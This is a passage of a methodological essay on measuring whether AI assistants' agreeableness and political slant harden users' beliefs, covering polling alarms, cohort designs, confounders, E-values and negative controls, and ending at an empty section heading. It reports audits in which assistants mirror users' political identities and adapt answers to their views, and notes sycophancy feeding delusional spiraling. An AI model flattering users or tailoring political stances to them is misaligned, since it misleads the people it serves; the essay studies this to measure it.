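A longer series for affective polarization comes from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that has included the 0-to-100 ratings of both parties since 1978. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro calculated that the average gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. This increase of 1.08 SD, or about 0.026 SD a year, happened before ChatGPT existed.

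At that pace, the gap grows by 0.034 SD, the benchmark for a small effect, about every 16 months. Polarization was likely to rise after 2022 anyway, so a rise is weak evidence that chatbots increase it. Researchers would have to show that polarization is rising faster than it would have without chatbots. The main survey now takes place only in presidential election years, so its 2024 reading is the only one since ChatGPT's launch. The survey has also moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones, which may affect how people rate the parties.

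### Alarm rules and slow drift

A simple alarm rule is to investigate whenever a reading is more than three standard errors above the baseline. In a monthly poll of 2,500 people with a design effect of 1.5, one standard error is about 0.0245 standard deviations (SD). If the average suddenly rose by 0.034 SD and stayed there, each poll would have about a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, and the average wait for an alarm would be about 19 months.

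A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses from month to month:

new sum = old sum + excess − 0.5, or zero if the result is negative

The excess is how many standard errors the latest reading is above the baseline. If the alarm goes off when the sum passes 5, this rule detects the same rise in about 6 months on average, with no more false alarms.

Both rules assume that researchers know the baseline. That is reasonable for a sudden change, but people have adopted AI assistants gradually, so a slow drift may have no clear start. If researchers keep updating the baseline with recent polls, the baseline will absorb the drift and the alarm may never go off. If they keep the old baseline, any background trend will eventually set off the alarm, whether or not AI has had an effect.

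Suppose a drift of 0.034 SD builds up over three years on top of the historical growth in polarization. The annual increase would rise by about 0.011 SD, from 0.026 to 0.037. If the same monthly poll ran for three years before the drift began and three years after, researchers could reliably detect only changes in the annual trend of about 0.019 SD or more. Even this assumes that they know when the drift began and that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. Larger polls would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't show what the trend would have been without AI.

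### Combining logs, audits and polls

Regular audits would help explain changes in the logs. If researchers sent the same messages to each assistant every month, through the apps people use, they could measure its agreement while holding the user and topic constant. A rise in agreement in both the audits and the logs would suggest the assistant had changed, while a rise only in the logs would suggest a change in the users, their topics or the sample. Monthly audits of Claude during 2025 could have helped Sharma and colleagues narrow down the causes of the increase in June.

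Repeated polls would measure the beliefs themselves, and the timing of changes would help researchers interpret them. If opinions on immigration began to harden months before assistants became more agreeable on the subject, the change in the assistants can't have started the hardening. An election might cause a rise in both the logs and the polls by making users more opinionated and the public more polarized at the same time. Audits that send assistants fixed messages would be less affected by the election, which would help researchers avoid blaming the assistants for its effects.

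Tracking more series also produces more false alarms. If researchers tracked 20 unrelated topics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. They could set stricter thresholds, or investigate only when two instruments agree, but either choice would make small effects harder to detect. Even if readings from all three instruments rose together, researchers wouldn't know whether the people who received more agreement were the ones whose beliefs had changed.

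## Cohort studies and dose-response curves

A cohort study can show whether the people who received more agreement are the ones whose beliefs changed. Researchers might ask people about immigration in January, record their conversations with assistants during the year, and ask them again in December. They could then estimate how much further people moved for each extra unit of dose:

change in belief = constant + (slope × dose) + adjustments for starting belief and other characteristics

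"Change" here should mean movement away from the middle, so that shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. The slope alone can't show whether the conversations caused the change.

No published cohort study appears to link the use of AI assistants to later changes in political beliefs or polarization. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, but they asked about awareness, use and perceptions of language models. Velez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. For now, the methods have to come from medicine, and the closest results come from research on loneliness.

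### Imitating a randomized trial

Epidemiologists often plan a cohort analysis by describing the randomized trial they would run if they could, then copying it as closely as their data allow. They call this target trial emulation. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sets out its components. Suppose the question is whether starting to discuss immigration with an ordinary assistant makes people's views on it more extreme a year later.

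1. Decide who is eligible. The study takes adults who have not discussed immigration with an assistant in the past six months, which researchers can check in donated chat histories. People who use assistants only for other things are eligible.
2. Define the exposure strategies. One is to discuss immigration with an assistant this month, and the other is not to.
3. Replace the lottery. A trial would assign people at random. In a cohort they choose, so researchers adjust for whatever led some of them to start, such as interest in politics or the strength of their views.
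4. Start the clock. Follow-up begins in the same month for both groups, when researchers check eligibility and record who starts.
5. Measure the outcome. Twelve months later, everyone answers the same questions about their position and how certain they are of it.
6. Compare the groups as they began. Someone who had one conversation and never returned to the subject still counts as a starter. This is the counterpart of a trial's intention-to-treat effect, the difference between groups as randomly assigned.
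7. Repeat the exercise every month and pool the results. A person who doesn't start in January can enter the February comparison, as a starter or a non-starter.

Breaking these rules has produced some badly wrong results in medicine. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis in which people who had taken statins for over four years had about one quarter the odds of lung cancer of people who took none (an odds ratio of 0.23). The long-term users had, by definition, stayed alive and on the drug for four years. When other researchers compared people starting statins with people not starting them, they found almost no difference in cancer risk (a hazard ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no difference).

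A belief study would make the same kind of mistake if it grouped people by their total conversations over the year. If a news story hardened someone's views in March and they then argued with an assistant every week from April, they would end up in the high-dose group. The study would credit the assistant with a change that came before most of the dose.

A study that enrolls people who already discuss politics with an assistant can miss effects that occurred before enrollment. In an early study of hormone therapy, women already taking it had less heart disease than women who weren't, but a later randomized trial found that the therapy increased the risk. When researchers reanalyzed the early study's data by comparing women starting therapy with women not starting it, they also found an increased risk. Similarly, suppose an assistant hardens people's views by 0.05 SD in the first two months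 and then has no further effect. A cohort of people who had used it for years would show no further hardening, and researchers might conclude that the assistant was harmless.

Restricting the study to starters requires a larger sample, though. The earlier estimate of 14,600 people to detect a shift of 0.034 SD assumed that half were exposed. If only 5% started discussing immigration with an assistant, the study would need about 77,000. Pooling monthly comparisons recovers some of the lost precision by using each person more than once. Target trial emulation aligns the groups in time, but they can still differ in ways that confound the comparison.

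### When beliefs and use affect each other

Comparing people who start using an assistant with people who don't shows the effect of starting, but a population study also needs to estimate the effect of continuing for months or years. This is harder because use and beliefs can affect each other. A conversation may change how a user feels about immigration, and how she feels may determine whether she has another conversation.

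*Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same problem in medical research on antidepressants and calls it a "double bind". Depression leads women to take the drug, so researchers should adjust for depression. But the drug also changes later depression, and adjusting for later depression removes part of the drug's effect from the estimate.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an imaginary cohort of 15,000 people in which the true effect is known. Its variables are abstract, but we can give them a political meaning. In each half of the year, people either discuss immigration with an assistant or don't. Some are angry about immigration in June, and some hold hard-line views in December. In this imaginary cohort, early use calms people down, so only 20% of early users are angry in June, compared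 with 60% of the others. Angry people are also more likely to use the assistant in the second half of the year.

| Analysis | Hard-line without any use | Hard-line with use all year | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 39% | 51% | 12 points more |
| Ordinary adjustment for anger in June | 59% | 59% | None |
| Weighting | 66% | 48% | 18 points fewer |

Only the last row is right. The raw comparison fails because most of the angry people used the assistant in the second half, so the people who never used it were unusually calm. The ordinary adjustment makes comparisons separately among angry people and among calm people, so it leaves out the reduction in anger caused by early use.

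Weighting solves the problem by letting people who made an unusual choice stand in for similar people who made the usual one. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of the choice they made, given their history. Of the 6,300 people who did not use the assistant early and were angry in June, only 630 did not use it later, so each of them counts as ten people. Of the 4,200 early non-users who were calm, 3,360 did not use it later, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted groups show what would have happened if anger had not influenced who used the assistant later.

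A marginal structural model is the equation that researchers then fit to the weighted data. It describes how the outcome would depend on use if researchers could set everyone's use themselves. In this cohort it is:

hard-line share = 66% − 14 points if used early − 4 points if used late

An equation that only counted months of use would not capture the greater effect of early use. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that the equation and the weights are separate, and that either can be wrong.

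The method works only if researchers have measured every important reason for using the assistant that also affects beliefs. It also needs every kind of person to include both users and non-users. If all the angry people had used the assistant, there would have been no angry non-users to compare them with, and even here the estimate depends heavily on 630 people. For beliefs, timing may be the biggest obstacle, because someone can read an upsetting story, get angry and open a chatbot within ten minutes, while researchers survey the cohort every four months. Chat histories would show when the conversation happened but usually not what the person believed just before it.

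### The loneliness cohort

The closest existing study, Folk and Dunn's (2026) *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, examined companionship and loneliness rather than political beliefs. It followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants could answer four surveys, four months apart, about how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given survey.

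Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later, so the influence seemed to run in both directions. The second was a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People with less connection again went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict less connection.

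The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use held up under both measures, but the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness depended on a single question. That question may have measured a feeling that changes faster than a person's social life. The result could also be chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. A belief cohort could easily face the same ambiguity, since the experiments on agreeable assistants showed clearer effects on certainty than on position. Researchers would therefore need to name their main outcome in advance.

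Dropout is another weakness. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, only 979 answered all four. If people who became very isolated were more likely to stop answering, the study would miss some of the strongest changes.

Randomized trials offer a partial check on the cohort. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressed mood and lowered life satisfaction. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also ate more meals alone.

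Smaller trials found no such harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day, and found no significant effect on social health after 21 days. In a trial of 296 students described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), two weeks with a supportive chatbot did no more to relieve loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. These results conflict with the French one less than they seem to, because trials of this size, without adjustment for starting answers, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, while the French trial could detect effects as small as about 0.05 SD.

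### When heavier use goes with worse outcomes

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment that shows the main danger in reading a dose-response relationship as cause and effect. They randomly assigned 981 people to a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

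None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. But people chose how long to use the chatbot, and those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

Randomization protects only the comparison between conditions. Comparing heavy users with light ones is an ordinary cohort analysis inside a trial, with all of a cohort's weaknesses, so it doesn't by itself establish that heavy use harmed people. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

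The experiment also doesn't show that use is harmless. It randomized the kind of conversation, not the amount, and had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one. The French trial did change the amount of use, and it found harm. In that case, the slope among voluntary users may have had the right sign, though not necessarily the right size.

A confounder can produce a steady gradient, even though such a gradient is often treated as good evidence of causation. Suppose interest in politics correlates at 0.3 with the number of conversations people have with assistants about immigration, and at 0.1 with how much their views later harden. Conversations and hardening will then correlate at about 0.03, and hardening will rise smoothly with the number of conversations, even if assistants have no effect. The benchmark effect of 0.034 SD would produce a correlation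 of about the same size if half the cohort were exposed and people's answers were as stable as in the earlier examples.

*From loneliness to depression*, a study of Norwegian university students, shows how much a gradient can shrink after adjustment for existing symptoms. Before adjustment, men who very often felt isolated had 16.5 times the risk of a major depressive episode. Adjusting for the anxiety and depression they already had reduced this to 3.5 times. The risk still rose with loneliness, and the smaller gradient looked just as orderly, so researchers could not have told from the shape of the original how much of it was due to earlier symptoms.

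### Randomly assigned doses

Assigning the dose at random avoids this problem. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* for a trait they call relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humor and claims to have feelings. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to a model's internal activity to make it warmer, or subtracted to make it colder. They multiplied the vector by five values from −1 to +1 to produce five versions of the same model. In a separate test, 297 people perceived the trait as rising steadily from one version to the next.

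Kirk and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest discussed British policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

People found the model most engaging and became most attached to it at a warmth setting of +0.5, and both engagement and attachment were lower at +1. A trial with only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about +0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either end of the scale.

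The trial also measured a non-political belief, that AI really is conscious. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions held this belief more strongly than those who had talked to the colder ones, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. Unlike attachment, the belief rose roughly linearly with the dose. Among people who had only a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Repetition may be what changes the belief, as Kirk and colleagues conclude, but the single-conversation group answered a month after talking to the AI, so a brief effect could also have faded by then.

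One result was reported as a number needed to harm, the epidemiological term for how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the conversations more while liking them less. For comparison, the 0.05 SD shift in the opening example produces one more hardliner for about every 350 people.

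These curves describe warmth rather than agreement, so they can't be applied to sycophancy, but the same method could be. Researchers could steer a model through five levels of agreement, find the level that matches commercial assistants, and measure people's beliefs after four weeks at each level. That would vary the excess agreement in each conversation. To learn what happens as conversations add up, researchers would also have to vary the number of conversations each person has.

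### What the curve implies for a mild dose

Heavy users are the easiest to study because any effect on them is probably larger, but most people rarely discuss politics with an assistant. The shape of the dose-response curve determines what a study of heavy users implies for everyone else.

Suppose a well-designed study finds that having 50 conversations a year about immigration hardens people's views by 0.10 SD. The table compares four dose-response curves that fit this result. It shows the effect each curve predicts for someone who has five conversations a year, and the last column gives the average effect in a population where 90% of people have five conversations and 10% have 50.

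| Curve | Description | Five conversations | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every conversation adds the same amount | 0.010 SD | 0.019 SD |
| Threshold | No effect at low doses | 0 | 0.010 SD |
| Saturating | Early conversations matter most, reaching half the maximum effect at five | 0.055 SD | 0.060 SD |
| U-shaped | Slight moderation up to 20 conversations, then hardening | −0.005 SD | 0.006 SD |

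The same finding about heavy users is compatible with population effects that differ about tenfold. On the saturating curve, light users account for over four fifths of the total effect, as in Rose's argument about many people at small risk. On the threshold curve, heavy users account for all of it, so there would be little reason to worry about anyone else.

There are arguments for each shape. If users move a fixed fraction of the way toward each piece of advice, the effect is nearly linear at first and then levels off as they approach the assistant's position. It would also level off if an assistant used its best arguments in the first few conversations. A U shape is plausible because early conversations may give people new information, which moderates them, while later ones mostly repeat their own views back to them. Parikh and colleagues allow for a similar curve in health. A threshold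 might arise if people can discount a little flattery but not a lot. However, in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spiraling, there was some added risk even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, so there may be no safe level for the few people who end up at the extremes.

A cohort could rule out some of these curves more easily than others. If it compared equal numbers of people who had five conversations and people who had none, with no confounding, about 5,600 people would be enough to detect the 0.055 SD difference that the saturating curve predicts. Detecting the 0.010 SD difference that the linear curve predicts would take about 169,000. Errors in the recorded dose make the curves harder to tell apart. If some people recorded as having five conversations really had 40, a sharp threshold would look like a gradual slope, and light users would seem to be affected when they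 were not.

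## Confounders and rival explanations

The sample sizes needed to tell dose-response curves apart are calculated as if users and non-users of assistants differed in nothing else that affects their beliefs. In real data they differ in many ways. The cause of an association can therefore be hard to identify, as a link between chatbots and vaccine myths shows.

### A link between chatbots and vaccine myths

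In its May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults, KFF asked about the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among people who used AI for health information at least weekly, 35% thought the claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for this. KFF also linked AI use to belief in other myths about measles and mRNA vaccines, but reported no such link for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

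The link remained statistically significant after KFF adjusted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. KFF's press release, *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026), also lists insurance status. KFF gives no adjusted percentages and doesn't mention adjusting the AI link for social media use or having a trusted doctor.

The raw difference is suspiciously large. If belief in the myth follows a normal curve, 35% and 20% are about 0.46 SD apart, more than 13 times the benchmark effect of 0.034 SD. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, ordinary chats moved each camp by only about 0.1 SD. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic with a chatbot weakened false beliefs.

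Agreeable assistants should also leave a different pattern. Most Americans reject the autism myth, so an assistant that sided with every user would mostly make people surer that it is false. It would make believers surer too, but few people would move from "probably false" to "probably true", and KFF's percentages show only which side people are on. KFF also found that people who used AI for health were somewhat more likely to give mixed and uncertain answers about the four myths, which looks more like doubt than growing certainty.

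### Explanations that need no effect of AI

People who distrust doctors may be more likely both to believe vaccine myths and to ask a chatbot. Among adults without a health care provider they trust, 39% believed the autism myth, compared with 24% of those who had one. The gap was even larger for the COVID-19 myth (46% against 24%). If distrust explained the whole association between AI use and the autism myth, AI use should also have been associated with the COVID-19 myth.

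Other people use chatbots because they can't see a doctor. In a KFF poll from February and March 2026, 19% of those who had used AI for health named the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to hear the myth corrected. Adjusting for insurance removes only part of this problem, because insured people can also struggle to get an appointment.

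Social media is another possible explanation. Belief in the autism myth was 37% among weekly users of social media for health information and 16% among those who never used it for health, a wider gap than for AI. If many people use both, a study could mistake the effects of social media for effects of chatbots. The two audiences differ, though. KFF found that people with lower incomes were more likely to use social media for health, while AI use varied less with income.

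Finally, doubt may come before chatbot use. A mother who has begun to worry about the MMR vaccine has a good reason to ask a chatbot about it. The poll would count her as a believer and an AI user even if the chatbot had told her the claim was false.

A single survey can't establish the order of events, which makes it unclear what to adjust for. If a chatbot agrees with a user's complaints about her doctor, her distrust may be a result of using the chatbot rather than a reason for it. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, call this the confounder-mediator dilemma and note that researchers sometimes report results both with and without the adjustment.

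National trends don't settle the question either. Weekly use of AI for health rose from 13% in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, according to KFF, while belief in the autism myth barely changed. Even if AI had caused the entire 15-point difference between users and non-users, 7 more weekly users per 100 adults would raise national belief by only about 1 point, too little for polls of this size to detect.

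### How strong a confounder would have to be

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to explain an association completely. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which here is 35% divided by 20%, or 1.75:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.75 + √(1.75 × 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A confounder could therefore explain the whole link if it were 2.9 times as common among weekly AI users as among people who never use AI for health, and also made belief in the myth 2.9 times as likely. A confounder that is weaker in one respect has to be stronger in the other. If the two ratios are a and b, the largest risk ratio it can produce is:

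a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

It reaches this maximum only if every weekly AI user has the confounder. People without a trusted provider were about 1.6 times as likely to believe the myth as people with one, so by this formula the lack of a provider can't produce a risk ratio above 1.6 and can't explain the whole link alone. Weekly use of social media for health has a ratio of 2.3, but it could explain the whole link only if nearly all weekly AI users did it, compared with about a quarter of people who never use AI for health. Shares of 48% and 12% in those groups would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.4, so social media could explain part of the link but probably not all of it. Earlier belief in the myth could easily be strong enough, since people who already believe a claim are much more likely to believe it later. These comparisons are rough because they use raw percentages.

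*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For KFF's figures, that end is a risk ratio of about 1.4, allowing for weighting, which gives an E-value of about 2.1. KFF doesn't give the adjusted ratio, which may well be lower still.

VanderWeele, who helped invent the E-value, and Mathur set no cutoff above which an E-value is reassuring. They also warn that with three or four important unmeasured confounders, researchers probably can't get a reasonable estimate. The link KFF reported may have that many.

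Small effects have low E-values. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* notes that researchers can approximate E-values for continuous outcomes by converting the effect to another scale. The usual conversion turns the benchmark of 0.034 SD into a risk ratio of about 1.03, which has an E-value of 1.2. An ordinary difference between users and non-users could produce an effect this small.

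### Confounders of political beliefs

Party affiliation has little to do with who uses chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them, counting independents who lean toward a party. If the parties are 1 SD apart on immigration, this difference in use would make the average views of users and non-users differ by only about 0.01 SD.

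The partisan gap in AI use is larger at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. If the parties' average positions were 1 SD apart, weekly users would be about 0.07 SD closer to the Democratic position than other workers, even if AI had changed nobody's mind. But the gap in use disappeared when Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, industry and occupation, so researchers who record these can largely remove this bias.

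Use of AI assistants may become more partisan. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues report no meaningful difference between the parties two years earlier. A cohort study that recorded party and AI use only at the start could miss a later partisan shift in use.

Interest in politics is a more serious problem. A newsletter article, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports that 9% of undecided voters expected to use a chatbot for information about the election, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. If people who have already taken sides use chatbots more, a simple comparison of users and non-users will make assistants look more polarizing than they are. Committed people's answers may also be more stable, and the resulting difference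 in regression to the mean would add to the bias.

Which assistant people choose also matters. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with others. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, although an earlier version had accommodated both.

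A liberal and a conservative who both use Grok every day may therefore receive different doses of agreement. Users of different products also differ. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* shows that 11% of men and 4% of women used Grok, while ChatGPT was equally popular with both. Comparing Grok users with other people therefore partly compares men with women, which could bias the result in either direction.

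Reverse causation usually makes assistants appear to harden people's views more than they do. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, which surveyed 1,000 people in March 2026, found that 7.9% had used a chatbot to gather information to win an argument. A yearly survey can't distinguish people whose views hardened before they did this from people whose views hardened because of the chatbot. If people used assistants mainly when they were beginning to doubt their own side, reverse causation would instead make the hardening effect look smaller than it is.

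News and elections can prompt political conversations with assistants and harden views in the same week. If users and non-users react equally, comparing the two groups cancels out the effect of the news or election. But people who follow politics closely probably react more and ask assistants more, so the comparison still tends to exaggerate the assistant's effect. Social media algorithms cause a similar bias if they show angry stories about immigration to people who then ask an assistant about those stories. Recording hours on social media isn't enough to correct for this, because two people can see very different posts in the same amount of time.

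Age is easier to measure, but leaving it out could seriously bias the comparison. People aged 65 and over make up about 11% of chatbot users and 35% of non-users, based on the rates of chatbot use in Gottfried and colleagues and the age distribution in KFF's poll. If older people's views hardened by just 0.14 SD more than everyone else's, non-users would appear to harden by 0.034 SD more than users, enough to hide the benchmark effect. If younger people's views hardened faster, the bias would go the other way.

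Education is a similar confounder because graduates use AI more. The direction of the bias depends on whether their views are hardening faster or slower than other people's.

### When users influence non-users

Even a study without confounding can underestimate the effect of assistants if users influence the people around them. Epidemiologists call this interference. Parikh and colleagues argue that it undermines the standard assumption that one person's exposure doesn't affect another's outcome. Nobody seems to have measured how large interference is for assistants.

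Suppose an assistant hardens its users' views by 0.05 SD, and conversations with users harden everyone else's by 0.015 SD. A perfect comparison of the two groups would find a difference of 0.035 SD. If half the population used the assistant, a researcher might multiply that difference by one half and report an average effect of 0.0175 SD. The real average would be 0.0325 SD, nearly twice as large.

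Interference can also enlarge the difference. A man whose sister lectures him with arguments from a chatbot might move away from her position, and become more moderate if she is an extremist. To address this problem, researchers would have to compare whole groups, such as towns or workplaces, that use assistants to different degrees and have little contact with each other. Adjusting for age or interest in politics doesn't solve it, nor does randomly assigning individuals.

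### An assistant's own slant

An assistant may also change beliefs by favoring the same side with every user, a tendency called slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Participants read summaries of two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. The summaries were all factually accurate and came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote in its default style or with a liberal or conservative framing.

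Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD, or about four times the benchmark. The difference was not significant within liberals, moderates or conservatives alone, so the evidence that the default summaries shifted opinions is not very strong.

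The liberal framing gave a clearer result. Compared with Wikipedia, it moved all three groups 0.18 to 0.21 points in the liberal direction. Slant should produce this pattern, shifting the average while hardly changing the distance between the groups. Agreement with users instead widens the spread and can leave the average unchanged.

Slant and agreement can occur together. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred from a user's statements, while its answers to a user it knew nothing about most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. Suppose slant moves everyone 0.03 SD to the left, and agreement moves everyone 0.034 SD toward the side they already favor. People on the left would then move 0.064 SD left, and people on the right would move 0.004 SD right. Researchers who studied only conservatives would conclude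 that the assistant had almost no effect.

With equally large camps and a suitable comparison group, researchers can separate the two:

slant = average of the two camps' movements to the left

agreement = half the difference between those movements

An assistant's slant can't always be separated cleanly from its agreeableness, because slant can also widen the spread of beliefs. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the conservative framing had a significant effect only on people who were already conservative, so slant can widen the spread if people accept only arguments they like. The spread would also widen if conservatives chose an assistant that leaned right and liberals chose one that leaned left.

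The experiment measured opinions right after people had read about obscure events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell expected well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have shown no effect. The 0.14 SD effect is therefore a poor estimate of how slant affects views on immigration.

### Negative controls

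Researchers can look for hidden bias by testing for an effect that should not exist. A negative-control outcome is something the exposure can't affect, and a negative-control exposure is something that can't affect the outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that a control used to detect confounding should also share the confounders of the association under study. If an "effect" appears anyway, those confounders may have produced it.

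For assistants, a good negative-control outcome is the change in a person's views before they first used one. If future users' views on immigration hardened by 0.03 SD more than other people's in the year before they started, the assistant can't have caused the difference. Views on a subject that people never discussed with the assistant are a riskier choice, because an assistant's agreement can spread to new topics. Timoneda found that after users had revealed their views on abortion, Grok also accommodated them on gun control.

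Using an assistant to write code could serve as a negative-control exposure, since it shouldn't change anyone's views on immigration. It shares confounders such as age and education with using an assistant to discuss politics, but probably not the most worrying one, interest in politics. A null result would therefore be little evidence that interest in politics isn't biasing the estimate.

*Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* warns against adjusting for a negative-control exposure by subtracting the false effect from the real one, because errors in measuring either exposure distort the result. *Negative controls* adds that measurement error or the selection of participants can produce a false effect, and that opposite biases can cancel and produce a misleading null result.

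Another approach uses many negative controls to estimate how large false effects tend to be. Bots and colleagues describe one such method, whose original demonstrations used 37 and 67 controls. Suppose a survey included 40 opinions that assistants couldn't have affected, and the false effects on them varied around zero with an SD of 0.03. An estimated effect of 0.034 SD on immigration views, with a standard error of 0.012, would normally be highly significant. If the standard error also included the variation in false effects, the estimate would be only about one standard error from zero.

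### Comparing siblings, or people with themselves

Sibling comparisons match a user with a brother or sister who doesn't use an assistant, which removes the influence of their shared upbringing. Differences between the siblings, such as one being more interested in politics, can still confound the results. Siblings also often talk to each other, which makes interference likely.

Sibling comparisons also increase the bias caused by errors in the recorded dose. Suppose self-reported use has a reliability of 0.4, and siblings' true use correlates at 0.5. Comparing siblings removes half the real variation in use but none of the random error, so reliability falls to 0.25. The estimated effect per unit of dose would then be a quarter of the true effect, instead of two fifths without the sibling comparison.

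Within-person comparisons test whether someone's views harden more in months when they discuss politics with an assistant than in months when they don't. This controls for every characteristic that stays the same, including upbringing and long-standing interest in politics, but not for an election, a new job or a sudden worry about immigration, which may be why the person opened the assistant that month. If an effect lasts for months, the months without these discussions are also a poor comparison.

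### Which confounders could exceed a few hundredths of an SD

A weak confounder can produce a false difference as large as the benchmark. If half the people in a single survey use an assistant, a trait that correlates at 0.13 with both use and belief produces a false difference of 0.034 SD, even though it explains only 1.7% of the variation in each. In a cohort study that measures change in belief, with a test-retest correlation of 0.8, the trait would need to correlate at about 0.16 with both use and change in belief.

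| Confounder | Bias in the apparent hardening effect | Could it exceed 0.034 SD? | Can researchers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics and existing commitment | Usually upward | Yes | Partly |
| Views that harden before use | Upward | Yes | Only with precise timing |
| News and elections | Usually upward | Yes, if users react more strongly | Partly |
| Social media algorithms | Upward if feeds harden views | Yes | Only with records of what people saw |
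| Choice of assistant | Either way | Yes | Partly, with the product and version |
| Age, education and occupation | Either way | Yes | Mostly |
| Party differences in overall chatbot use | Either way | Unlikely at present | Mostly |

These are judgments about plausible sizes, since no study has measured most of these biases for political beliefs. Interest in politics and views that harden before people start using an assistant are probably the most serious confounders, because they can be strong and are hard to measure at the right time. Fang and colleagues' experiment shows why such confounders matter, since voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes although none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

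Even good adjustment for confounders may leave a bias larger than the effect being measured. If the confounders together created a false difference of 0.20 SD and researchers removed 80% of it, the remaining 0.04 SD would be larger than the benchmark effect. Interviewing more people would make the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

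## Natural experiments from product launches and model updates

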